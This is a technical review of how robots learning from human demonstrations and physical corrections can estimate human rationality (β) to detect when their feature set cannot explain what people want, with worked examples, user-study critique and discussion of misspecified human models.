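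The result for D depends on which weights the engineer permits. If negative weights were allowed, the class could include (−0.707, −0.707), the objective of someone who wants the cup high up and close to the laptop. At β = 2, that objective predicts D with a probability of 0.67, twice the chance level, so the robot would not raise the flag. It would accept this implausible objective as the explanation for D, even though the person only wanted to keep a shirt clean.

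### Why θ needs a fixed length

The likelihood depends only on the product of β and θ. Weights of (1, 0) with β = 2 predict the same behaviour as weights of (200, 0) with β = 0.01. If the robot could choose weights of any length, it could explain the same demonstrations equally well with a high β or a low one, so a low β would mean nothing. Bobu and colleagues therefore require every θ to have length one, so that values of β can be compared.

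The problem is common to models of this type. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes it for an observer of competitive games who tries to infer both what the players want and how rational they are. A rational player in a low-stakes game behaves just like an erratic player in a high-stakes one, so the observer can't tell them apart without some further restriction.

Fixing the length also excludes the zero objective, which would pass any test based on the suboptimality gap. The robot can still treat every path as equally likely by setting β = 0, but Bayes' rule favours this only if the objectives in the class predict the demonstrations worse.

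The units of the features still matter. If the engineer expresses both penalties in units a tenth of the size, all the costs become ten times larger, and a β of 0.2 then has the same effect as a β of 2 did before. Bobu and colleagues say that the absolute value of β has no universal meaning. They recommend calibrating the threshold ε on a few simulated trajectories, so that the engineer can see what values β takes on this task when the robot has the relevant feature and when it doesn't.

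### Making the calculation feasible

With a real arm, the robot can't list every trajectory the person might have chosen, and θ and β can take infinitely many values, so neither sum in the method can be computed exactly. Bobu and colleagues approximate both by summing over finite lists of trajectories and of θ and β values.

For the trajectories, they draw random weights of length one, have a standard planning program find a good path for each, and collect 1,500 such paths. For θ, they let each of the three weights be 0, 0.5 or 1 and rescale the results to length one. After they remove duplicates and the zero vector, 19 objectives remain. None has a negative weight, partly because of the features they chose and partly because of what the planning program could handle. For β, they use nine values from 0.01 to 100, each about three times the one before. This leaves 171 pairs of θ and β, all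 equally likely at the start. The robot does the calculation after the demonstrations are over, so speed isn't critical. (Corrections require a faster estimate, because the robot has to react while it is moving.)

Bobu and colleagues say their way of sampling trajectories works well in practice, but they can't justify it theoretically. The sampling matters because the list of trajectories defines what counts as random behaviour. Suppose the engineer adds 17 clumsy paths to the three-path example, each with costs of (3, 3). Someone choosing at random among the 20 paths would produce D only 5 percent of the time. The probabilities at β = 2 hardly change, because a person following any of the three objectives would almost never take a clumsy path. After one demonstration of D, the robot now assigns a probability of 0.68 to β = 2, even though the person has done the same thing as before. Bobu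 and colleagues largely avoid this problem because every path on their list is a planner's attempt to do well on some mixture of the robot's features. Still, an engineer can't judge a value of β without knowing which paths the robot compared the demonstration with.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, avoid the list of trajectories. They study shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard and the robot helps once it has guessed what the person is trying to do. They assume that near the best trajectory the cost is shaped like a bowl, which gives the sum over trajectories a simple formula. The most likely value of β for a given objective is then

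β̂ = tk / (2 × gap)

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of values in each robot command, such as one speed for each joint. The gap is how much more the whole movement will cost than the best possible one, assuming that the person does everything perfectly from now on. For an arm with seven joints, after 20 time steps, a gap of 7 gives a β of 10, and a gap of 700 gives a β of 0.1.

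According to the formula, a low β under every objective means that the suboptimality gap per time step is large under every objective. Dividing by time makes sense because a longer movement gives the person more opportunities to make small mistakes. A gap of zero would make β infinite, so Zurek and colleagues add a small constant to the gap, which amounts to assuming in advance that very high values of β are unlikely.

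### Certainty about the wrong objective

Suppose an engineer fixes β at 2 in the three-path example, and the person demonstrates D 200 times. The equal-weight objective gives D a probability of 0.1084, and the other two give it 0.1065. The ratio is only about 1.0176, but over 200 demonstrations it compounds to about 33. The robot therefore assigns the equal-weight objective a probability of 33/35, or 0.94.

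After 200 demonstrations of path D, the robot has settled on an objective that gives D a probability of only 0.11, compared with 0.33 if the path were picked at random. The robot's certainty about θ shows only that this objective fits the demonstrations better than the others in the class. It doesn't show that the class is adequate, even though by most standards a robot this certain has learned what the person wants.

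If the robot also infers β, the same 200 demonstrations make β = 0 more than 10⁹⁷ times as probable as β = 2. The three objectives each keep a probability of one third, and the test still flags the objective class.

The false conclusion changes with the value of β. If the engineer fixes β at 0.2 instead of 2, the laptop and height objectives each predict D with probability 0.310, and the equal-weight objective predicts it with probability 0.303. After 200 demonstrations, the probability of the equal-weight objective is below 0.01. On the same evidence, the robot has gone from near-certainty that the person weighs both features equally to near-certainty that the person cares about only one of them. Changing the scaling rule also has a large effect. If the weights have to sum to one, the equal-weight objective becomes (0.5, 0.5), and with β fixed at 2 the robot assigns it a probability of 0.96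 after only 10 demonstrations.

Zurek and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated arm programmed with two possible goals. They gave it an ideal path to a third goal, and β stayed low for both programmed goals throughout. A robot that considered only the relative probability of the two goals quickly became certain of one of them, because the path was less unlikely under that goal than under the other. This took far fewer than 200 demonstrations, because every step of a movement adds evidence and small differences can build up within a few seconds.

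Fixing β too high also causes problems when the class is adequate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if someone who cares only about the laptop slips and takes path B, that choice has probability 0.107 under their true objective at β = 2, 0.018 at β = 4 and 0.0025 at β = 6. In simulations with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Underestimating β is therefore safer if the right objective is in the class, but it doesn't protect the robot when that objective is missing, as the result for β = 0.2 shows.

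### Twelve people and a seven-jointed arm

Bobu and colleagues first checked the method on paths from a planning program. When the program minimised the cup's distance from the table, which was one of the robot's features, the belief peaked at the correct weights and the highest available β. When a person demonstrated the same behaviour by hand, the belief still peaked at the correct weights, but at a lower β. Then they had the program plan a path that also kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for. The belief spread almost evenly over all 19 objectives, at the lowest values of β. Human clumsiness can't explain the low β here, because a program planned the path.

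The researchers then recruited 12 people to guide a real arm. Each participant practised first, with the arm's motors cancelling its weight. Because the researchers told participants what to care about in each of four scenarios, they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. The robot always had its effort, table and laptop features. For each scenario, the researchers looked at the belief after one demonstration and after all 12 together. They expected a high β at the correct weights when the robot had the feature, and a low β at all weights when it didn't.

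In the first scenario, participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop to avoid spilling coffee on it. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights, (0, 0, 1). Participants had plenty of room for error, because every path outside the laptop's penalty sphere gets a perfect score.

For one good demonstration, the belief peaked at a β of about 100. For all 12 together, it peaked at about 1. Bobu and colleagues attribute the drop to the two participants who came too close to the laptop. The robot has to find a single β for the whole set, and a high β heavily penalizes imperfect paths. At β = 100, an extra cost of 0.1 makes a path about 22,000 times less likely, while at β = 1 it makes the path only about 10 percent less likely. Two careless demonstrations can therefore rule out the highest values. The belief also concentrated more tightly on the correct weights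 than it had after one demonstration, so the robot reasonably became more certain of what people wanted even as its estimate of their precision fell.

In another scenario, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, which was also a feature the robot had. Their gradual descents didn't match the formula's optimum, and after a single demonstration the belief favoured several objectives with a large table weight but had no clear peak. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot settled on the correct weights, (0, 1, 0), with a reasonably high β. Pooling helps here because the demonstrations all favour the correct objective. If that objective makes each demonstration 1.5 times as likely as its closest rival does, 12 of them favour it by about 130 to 1.

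The same accumulation of small advantages misled the robot with a fixed β. But in the table scenario, β was free to fall to 0.01 and didn't, because the table objective predicted people's movements better than chance, even though nobody's movements were quite optimal under it.

When participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no matching feature, and β was low for every objective, both for the single demonstration that Bobu and colleagues highlight and for all 12 together. With all 12, even more of the probability was on the lowest values of β, so the extra demonstrations strengthened the warning, as the second demonstration of D did in the three-path example.

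The fourth scenario exposed a weakness. People were again told to keep the cup away from their body, but they started from a different position, and their demonstrations fell into two groups. In one group, people took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and β was low for every objective. In the other, the path that avoided the body also happened to stay well away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was avoiding the laptop. Allowing for human error doesn't help here. The laptop feature gives a perfect score to every path that stays far enough from the laptop, whatever the person's reason for taking it, so judged by that feature these demonstrations contained no error.

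With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot's confidence stayed low, although the laptop objective had a slightly higher β than the rest. Bobu and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the robot either found weights that would let it do the original task or reported low confidence. But the combined result depended on the mix of paths. The group that ignored the laptop kept β low, and if everyone had taken the other route, the robot would probably have been wrong and reported high confidence.

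In *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, a short summary of the work, Bobu (2020) claims that the method would "always" infer low values of β from poorly explained input, regardless of the number of demonstrations. This is true of the third scenario but not of the fourth.

The study is good evidence that β behaves as intended when the missing feature is unrelated to the known ones. It is much weaker evidence of how often the test would be right in ordinary use. The results are mostly plots of the belief for one chosen demonstration and for the full set, and the researchers didn't apply a threshold and count false alarms and missed detections. They also chose the robot's three features after collecting the demonstrations, so they already knew what people had done. Pooling demonstrations from 12 people made sense only because everyone had the same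 instructions. In a household where one person worries about the laptop and another about the table, a robot that pooled their demonstrations could get a low β even if it had both features.

### Tests since 2020

Bobu and colleagues submitted the paper in April 2019 and revised it that October. About seven years later, there doesn't seem to be a published replication of the four scenarios, or a version with more people, more features and a threshold fixed in advance. Later work has mostly applied the idea.

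Zurek and colleagues came closest to a new test, in which 11 people used a keyboard to steer a simulated seven-jointed arm. Participants moved the arm to a goal the robot knew, moved it to an unknown goal, and poured out a cup at an unknown place. On the two unknown tasks, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys when the robot helped less at low β than when it assumed a β of one and based its help on its distance from the most likely goal. On the known goal, scaling by β was no worse. The results suggest that β is informative for a very different kind of class, made up of a few goals instead of mixtures of features. They are only indirect evidence about detection, though, because the study measured how well people completed the tasks, not how often the robot correctly detected that a goal was missing. Most participants also had a technical background, and a simulated arm is easier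 to steer than a real one.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) uses the test to decide when the robot should ask the person to teach it a new feature. The robot asks if the estimated β is below a threshold, which it takes to mean that its existing features are insufficient. A false alarm wastes the person's time, and a missed detection means that the robot never asks.

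Merker and colleagues (2026) question whether one β is enough to describe a person who attends to some features more than others. They give each feature its own confidence parameter βᵢ, so that the probability of a trajectory depends on the sum of βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(x) over the features. This is more realistic, but it brings back the problem that the unit-length rule solved. Each weight θᵢ appears only in a product with its own βᵢ, so even with the length of θ fixed, we can no longer tell whether a person doesn't care about a feature or isn't attending to it.

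Merker and colleagues therefore decide which features the robot should ask about without reading the βᵢ from the fit. They measure how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next and compare this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it. Their user study, like the 2020 one, had 12 participants and a real arm. The researchers told participants which four things to care about, and the robot had a feature for each, so the study doesn't test whether a robot can detect a missing feature.

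## Can the test run while a person corrects the robot?

Someone who pushes the arm mid-task expects it to change course right away. Bobu and colleagues would ideally have the robot process a push 60 times a second, which leaves about 17 milliseconds to interpret it and plan a new path. Estimating θ and β together takes far too long, so they split the problem into two smaller calculations that run in close to real time.

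### Pushes as evidence

Robot arms have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, an arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path, so it gives way when someone pushes and returns when they let go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that the push is also information about how the robot should do its task. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people usually intervene because the path is wrong, which implies that the objective that produced it is wrong too.

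In the method that grew out of this work, the robot keeps a single best guess of the weights, θ̂. It compares its planned path, x_R, with its estimate of the path the person wanted, x_D, and changes the weights in proportion to the difference in features:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. If someone pushes the cup down, the total distance to the table falls, so the weight on that distance rises and the robot carries the cup lower for the rest of the task.

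This standard update always learns fully from a correction. In an example from the 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues, a person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also changes the cup's height, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table. This is unintended learning, a change to the weights of known features caused by input meant to correct something else.

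Unintended learning can happen even when the class is adequate, because it's hard to push a seven-jointed arm in a way that changes only one thing. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Losey and colleagues address this by updating only the feature most closely correlated with the correction. This helps when the person meant to correct one of the robot's features, but if they meant something else, the robot still learns a false preference, although only about one feature.

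### Why the joint estimate is too slow

The robot could compare each demonstrated path with a list that the researchers had prepared in advance. But it has to compare a correction with the other pushes the person could have given at that moment. The effect of each push depends on the robot's current path, so the comparison changes whenever the robot changes its plan.

The list of objectives also grows quickly with the number of features. If each weight can take three values, there are 27 combinations with three features and 59,049 with ten, and the robot has to test each one with every value of β. Bobu and colleagues say this would generally be too slow even with a small number of features.

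### Measuring wasted effort

The robot first has to guess where the person wanted the arm to go. It does this by bending its planned path in the direction of the push:

x_D = x_R + μA⁻¹ũ

Here ũ contains the push at the current time step and zeros at all others. The number μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A spreads the bend over neighbouring points so the path stays smooth. The robot then calculates the features of the bent path, Φ(x_D).

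The push, u, is a list of the torques the person exerts on the joints, and ‖u‖² is the sum of their squares. In the model, people want a good path but prefer less effort, so they roughly minimise θ · Φ(x_D) + λ‖u‖², where λ is the weight on effort.

To estimate β without knowing θ, Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides what feature values the path should have and then chooses a push to achieve them. Pushes that produce the same feature values have the same θ · Φ(x_D), so this term cancels out of the noisily rational formula, leaving only the effort. The robot uses a standard optimiser to find u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same features. If the person pushed much harder than u*, they were probably trying to change something other than those features.

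The formula still contains an integral over possible pushes, which the researchers approximate with a bell curve. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of β is then

(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

where k is the number of action dimensions, or seven for an arm with seven joints. Setting the slope to zero gives the most likely value:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The 2018 version omits λ from this formula, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. Suppose k = 7 and λ = 1. If a person's push has a squared effort of 4.1 and the smallest sufficient push has 4, then β̂ = 7 / (2 × 0.1) = 35. If a second person's push has a squared effort of 9 and the smallest sufficient push has 1, then β̂ = 7 / (2 × 8) ≈ 0.44. Almost all of the first person's effort went into the change that the robot measured, while most of the second person's went into something the robot's features don't capture.

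When a feature changes in proportion to the push, the push can be split into a useful part, which changes the feature, and a wasted part at right angles to it. The formula for β̂ then reduces to k divided by the product of 2λ and the squared size of the wasted part. In the two examples, the pushes were about 9 and 71 degrees away from the most efficient direction.

However, β̂ depends on force as well as direction, so it isn't a pure measure of how well someone aimed. A light nudge of size 0.3 that is 60 degrees off has a β̂ of 52, while a firm push of size 3 that is 20 degrees off has a β̂ of 3.3. By this measure, the nudge is better explained than the push, even though its aim is worse. But the nudge changes the feature only about 5 percent as much, so learning from it by mistake does less harm.

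Removing θ from the calculation also narrows what the test can detect. The test for demonstrations checks whether any permitted objective explains the behaviour, whereas β̂ measures only whether the push was an efficient way to change the features. Suppose a person wants the cup high above some papers, but the class can't express this because it has no negative weights. The person pushes the cup straight up. That is the most efficient way to change the distance to the table, so β̂ is high even though the class is inadequate. The correction test can therefore reveal a missing feature, but not that the range of weights is too narrow.

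Because people often change several features by accident, Bobu and colleagues calculate a separate β̂ for each feature. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of features. Separate estimates also avoid a problem with large classes. Matching seven independent features at once would usually fix all seven torques, so u* would equal u for almost any push.

The drawback is that a deliberate correction of two features can look inefficient for both. Suppose a person lowers the cup and straightens it with one push. Each change alone needs a squared effort of 4, and the two efforts are at right angles, so the whole push has a squared effort of 8. Half of that looks wasted for either feature, and β̂ is 0.88 for both.

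### From β̂ to a change in the weights

A β̂ of 35 means little by itself, because its size depends on λ and the units of torque. Bobu and colleagues therefore collect pushes from people they have told what to correct, so they know whether the robot has the relevant feature (E = 1) or lacks it (E = 0). They calculate β̂ for each push and, for each feature, fit one curve to the values for explained pushes and another to the values for unexplained ones. The choice of λ then makes no difference, as long as the robot uses the same λ later.

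When a new push arrives, the robot compares the heights of the two curves at the push's β̂. It assumes at first that explained and unexplained pushes are equally likely. If the curve for explained pushes is nine times as high as the other curve at that point, the probability that the push is explained is 0.9.

The robot's estimate depends on the equal starting odds. Suppose the curve for unexplained pushes is four times as high as the curve for explained ones. The robot then gives the push a 0.2 probability of being explained. But if nine out of ten corrections in a particular home concerned features the robot has, the right probability would be 0.69, and the robot would be too quick to disregard corrections.

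The probability, p, then determines how much of the standard update the robot makes:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − αw(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

w = p e^(−θ̂′·ΔΦ) / (p e^(−θ̂′·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)g)

ΔΦ is short for Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R). The model treats feature changes from unexplained pushes as random noise around zero, and g is the height of the noise's bell curve at the observed change. The new weights appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve it numerically. If p is 1, w is 1 and the robot makes the standard update. If p is 0, the weights stay the same.

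In between, w is not equal to p. Take a robot with one feature, a current weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. A push lowers the feature by 1, and the noise curve has a standard deviation of 1. The new weight is then:

| Probability that the push is explained | New weight |
|---|---|
| 1 (standard update) | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

When a push is 90 percent likely to be unexplained, this robot still makes more than a third of the standard update. Different feature units or a different noise curve would change these numbers. Bobu and colleagues show that if the curve is far too narrow or far too wide, g falls towards zero and the robot goes back to learning from every push. They set the width with the same labelled pushes, and say they can't yet automate this calibration.

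After updating the weights, the robot plans a new path. This takes longer than a sixtieth of a second, and the robot doesn't respond to further pushes until it has finished. The person typically keeps pushing until they feel the arm change course, then lets go.

In one illustration, the robot's only feature was distance from the table, and a person kept trying to turn the cup upright. With the standard update, the weight on table distance moved up and down and the arm's path wavered. With the new update, β̂ was low and the weight barely changed. When the person instead pushed the cup towards the table, both methods learned roughly the right weight. The new update can't teach the robot to hold the cup upright, but it prevents the robot from learning something false about the table.

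### Recorded pushes from 12 people

To test whether β̂ separates the two kinds of push, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people who hadn't taken part in the demonstration study. The arm carried a cup along a fixed path without learning. Participants pushed the arm once per run to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The researchers recorded the torques and joint positions, then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known different subsets of the features. They could therefore use the same push as an explained example with one subset and an unexplained example with another.

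β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes had values close to zero, while explained pushes had a higher average and a much wider spread, presumably because some people pushed more accurately than others. The unexplained pushes also changed the robot's known features by more than a negligible amount, so a robot using the standard update would have learned from them.

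The low p-value shows that the average β̂ differs between explained and unexplained pushes. An engineer also needs to know whether β̂ can classify individual pushes, and the evidence for that is weaker. The F statistic implies that the difference between the two groups accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in β̂, excluding any variation the analysis attributed to other factors. This probably understates how useful β̂ is, because its formula divides by wasted effort, so a few very efficient pushes can produce enormous values that dominate the variation. Still, the wide spread among explained pushes suggests that some of them had low values too.

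Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2020 paper reports how often the robot would wrongly treat an explained push as unexplained (the false-alarm rate) or an unexplained push as explained (the miss rate). The researchers didn't need these rates to run the gradual update, which can work without a cut-off. However, Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low, or discard the push entirely. Anyone building such a robot would need to know how often it would interrupt people for no reason or ignore a correction it should have understood.

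The effective sample is also smaller than 521. The analysis included more than 500 values of β̂, but they came from only 12 people, and one push could supply several.

### Does it reduce unintended learning?

The researchers then ran a separate user study, also with 12 people, in which the robot learned during the task. Ten participants had a technical background, and none had used this robot before. The study used a 2 by 2 design to compare the standard update with the new one, both when the robot had the feature that people had to correct and when it didn't.

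In two of the four tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Participants saw the faulty path and then the path they should teach. They practised once, completed two recorded rounds and answered a survey before repeating the procedure with the other method. They didn't know how the methods worked, and the order was random.

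Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the difference between the features of the target path and those of the path the robot took. They also measured how far the weights moved during learning, since they move farther when the robot keeps revising them. The table shows their comparisons of the two methods, with p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature known |
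|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the new update (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance the weights travelled | Shorter with the new update (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The new update helped when the class lacked the feature, and the study found no sign that it hurt when the class had it, which is the pattern a useful test should produce. The second finding is less secure, because finding no significant difference among 12 people doesn't prove that the methods perform equally well. To show that the new update is no worse, the researchers would have had to choose the largest loss they could accept and rule out anything bigger. The p-value of 0.9991 does suggest that the average difference in regret was small compared with the noise.

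Participants reported less unintended learning with the new update (p = 0.0046). The questions included whether they had to undo their corrections and whether the robot had spoiled parts of the task that were already right. Participants didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). That makes sense, since the new update doesn't give the robot the missing feature.

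Both papers report F(1,7) = 9.15 and a p-value of 0.0046 for unintended learning, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.019, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The difference would be significant at the 5 percent level either way. A bigger limitation is that the papers report one test for each group of questions across the whole survey, although the hypothesis about unintended learning concerned only the tasks with a missing feature.

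Showing everyone the same target path gave the researchers a correct answer to measure against. It also made the task easier than it would be at home, where people may not know exactly what they want until they see the robot do something else. The instructions also differed between conditions: participants were told to correct any other unwanted changes when the feature was missing, and that the robot should be compliant when it was known. This makes comparisons between known and missing features harder to interpret, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between the two updates, because people had the same instructions for both.

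The calibration raises a more serious doubt. The robot's curves came from pushes recorded in the earlier study, in which people corrected table distance, body distance and cup angle. Table distance and cup angle were also the features missing in the user study, so the engineers already had examples of people trying to correct the feature the robot lacked. The most worrying missing features are those nobody has thought of, and nobody can collect labelled examples of them in advance. The curves might still work if pushes to correct unfamiliar features waste effort in much the same way, but the study didn't test this.

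### Later comparisons

A later study gives some idea of how the caution might hinder learning when no relevant feature is missing. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to adjust the standard update so that a robot would learn the right weights even from clumsy pushes. They compared it with Bobu and colleagues' update and with the rule that changes one feature at a time. Twelve people taught a seven-jointed arm three tasks, and the robot had all the relevant features. StROL had significantly lower regret and needed less correction time than either alternative. With both older methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections, while others spent a long time correcting the robot and still got a poor result.

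Mehta and colleagues warn that a robot using Bobu and colleagues' update may learn nothing from a very noisy person. This follows from the method, since a clumsy push about a known feature wastes effort just as a push about a missing feature does. But their user study can't show how much of the update's poor performance came from such false alarms. It didn't include the standard update, and StROL had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on likely preferences that included the correct answers to two of the three tasks. In their simulations with a robot arm, StROL no longer did significantly better than Bobu and colleagues' update when that prior information was wrong (p = 0.31).

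Researchers now have enough recorded corrections to attempt a larger test. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn what they valued, using both the corrections and the robot's movement before each one. The earlier movement was particularly useful for predicting when people would step in. β̂ doesn't use this information, because it depends only on the push and the robot's planned path. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't test missing features, so we don't yet know whether the timing of a correction could help a robot detect that its class lacks one.

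## What else makes a demonstration look unexplainable?

A low β means that the robot predicted the person's behaviour badly. The robot's prediction depends on both its objective class and its model of the person, which covers the options they had, how they choose among them, and what they were trying to achieve by demonstrating. A mistake in that model can make a demonstration look unexplainable even when the class contains what the person wants. An engineer who blames the class will then look for a missing feature instead of correcting the model of the person.

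In the three-path example, one person is worried about their shirt, which is outside the class, and demonstrates path D three times. A second person cares only about the laptop, which the class covers, but struggles with the robot's arm and produces A, B and D once each. The second person's three paths have a probability of 0.037 at β = 0. At β = 2, they have a probability of 0.009 under the laptop and height objectives and 0.021 under the equal-weight objective. β = 0 is therefore more probable for every objective, so the robot raises the flag for the second person as well as the first.

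An engineer who looked at the paths would notice that the first person was consistent. But suppose a third person also cares only about the laptop and sits where they can only drag the arm along D. Their demonstrations are identical to the first person's, so you can't determine from the demonstrations alone whether the robot is missing a feature or the person couldn't reach far enough to demonstrate a different path.

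Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally in 2018 that behaviour alone usually can't determine both what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions, even if we favour the simplest combination of the two. As *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out, a robot must therefore either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data.

### Movements the person can't make

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe someone using a joystick to teach an assistive arm to carry coffee upright. The person can't coordinate all the joints, and their best attempt spills 75 percent of the coffee. A person's choice set is the set of movements they could have demonstrated, and robots usually assume that it includes every movement the arm can make.

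Suppose the robot compares five movements, which spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the coffee, and the cost is the share spilled. The person tries to keep the cup upright but spills 75 percent. At β = 2, this attempt has a probability of 0.10, half of what random choice would give, so the robot infers a low β and suspects that its objective class is inadequate. If the class also includes a preference for spilling, that objective gives the attempt a probability of 0.26, so the robot doesn't suspect a problem and learns to spill coffee. But if the robot knew that the person could manage only the two worst movements, the objective of keeping the cup upright would give the attempt a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.50 at random, and the robot would learn the right objective.

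Jonnavittula and Losey recommend that robots err towards a small choice set, made up of the demonstrations and similar or simpler movements, such as noisier versions of the same path. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing. They report that their method inferred people's objectives better than existing methods did in simulations and a user study.

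This caution is less useful for testing a class. If the robot's model includes only one possible movement for the person, every objective predicts that movement with certainty at every β, and the robot can never flag the class as inadequate. A small choice set therefore prevents false alarms partly by making the test less able to detect an inadequate class.

### Options the person never considered

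People also overlook things they could easily have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) simulated this in a grid of squares, some of which contained lava. The reward depended on lava, on reaching a goal square and on the number of steps. In one case, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the end of the journey and considered only paths that finished on the goal square. A better path avoided the lava but finished elsewhere. The person therefore demonstrated a long path through some lava, and the robot wrongly assumed they had considered the better path and rejected it.

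The true reward was always among the robot's candidates. Even so, the robot ended up less certain than one that knew the person's real options (by 0.614 in entropy, a measure of uncertainty) and chose a path with 0.666 less reward. Freedman and colleagues kept β fixed, so they measured bad inferences rather than false alarms, but a robot that estimated β would have had the same misleading evidence.

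They also drew choice sets at random, with 24 pairs for each kind of error. Regret is the reward lost because the robot was wrong about the person's options, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Could the person have given the best demonstration in either set? | The robot's list of the person's options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra ones | −0.04 |
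| Yes | Leaves some out and includes extra ones | −0.001 |
| No | Includes extra ones | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and includes extra ones | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, and the last average is high because of a few very large regrets, the worst of which was 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, both of the person's options were long paths through lava, and they took the slightly better one. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked lava and long paths.

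Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other. Suppose the person would give the same demonstration whether choosing from the robot's list or from their real options. Swapping the two sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which seems to contradict Jonnavittula and Losey. The table suggests that the right choice depends on whether the person can give the best demonstration. If they can, a list that is too long does slightly better than one that is too short. If they can't, the robot loses 0.228 on average with the long list, compared with 0.04 with a list that contains only things the person could do. People who struggle with a joystick usually can't give the best demonstration, so the shorter list seems better for them. These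 figures come from random choice sets and simulated people, though, and real choice sets may behave differently.

If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list of their options, the robot can tell that the list is wrong, whatever the person's objective is. Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then revert to a safe default.

### Consistent mistakes and private information

The noisily rational model treats errors as random, but many human errors recur. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who plans at most four steps ahead in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person sees only the bottom reward and walks towards it. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In tests on random decision problems and a simulated car, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality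 did much more harm than the irrationality itself. Some biases made the reward easier to infer if the robot knew about them.

If a person makes the same mistake in every demonstration, it doesn't average out, and further demonstrations will push β down just as they do when a feature is missing. A warning that gets stronger with more data is therefore good evidence that random errors didn't cause it, but the cause could still be a mistake the person keeps making.

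People may also act on information that the robot doesn't have. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who always give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. A noisily rational model would fit the record perfectly if β times the difference in reward were about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of three), even though no doctor chose at random. Benac and colleagues say that whether to attribute such decisions to mistakes or to missing data depends on whether we trust the data collection or the doctors more.

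In this case the alarm would be justified, because the objective depends on something the class can't express. But if the robot's cameras can already see the person's body, the repair is different from the one for the coffee drinker's shirt, because someone would have to start measuring blood pressure before an engineer could write a cost for it.

### Doing the task or teaching it

A person who knows the robot is learning may exaggerate. To teach a robot to avoid the laptop efficiently, they might swing the cup in a wide arc that they would never use when alone. If the robot assumes they are just doing the task, the extra effort looks like a mistake and lowers β under the correct objective.

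Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call people literal when they just do the task and pedagogic when they choose actions that inform the learner. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are teaching. Let U(person, robot) be how well the pair does, measured for example by how accurately the robot infers the reward. Milli and Dragan prove that

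U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof has one step for each inequality. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. Second, pedagogic people are assumed to do at least as well with a literal robot as literal people do. Third, the literal robot is by definition the best response to a literal person. So wrongly assuming that people are teaching is never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

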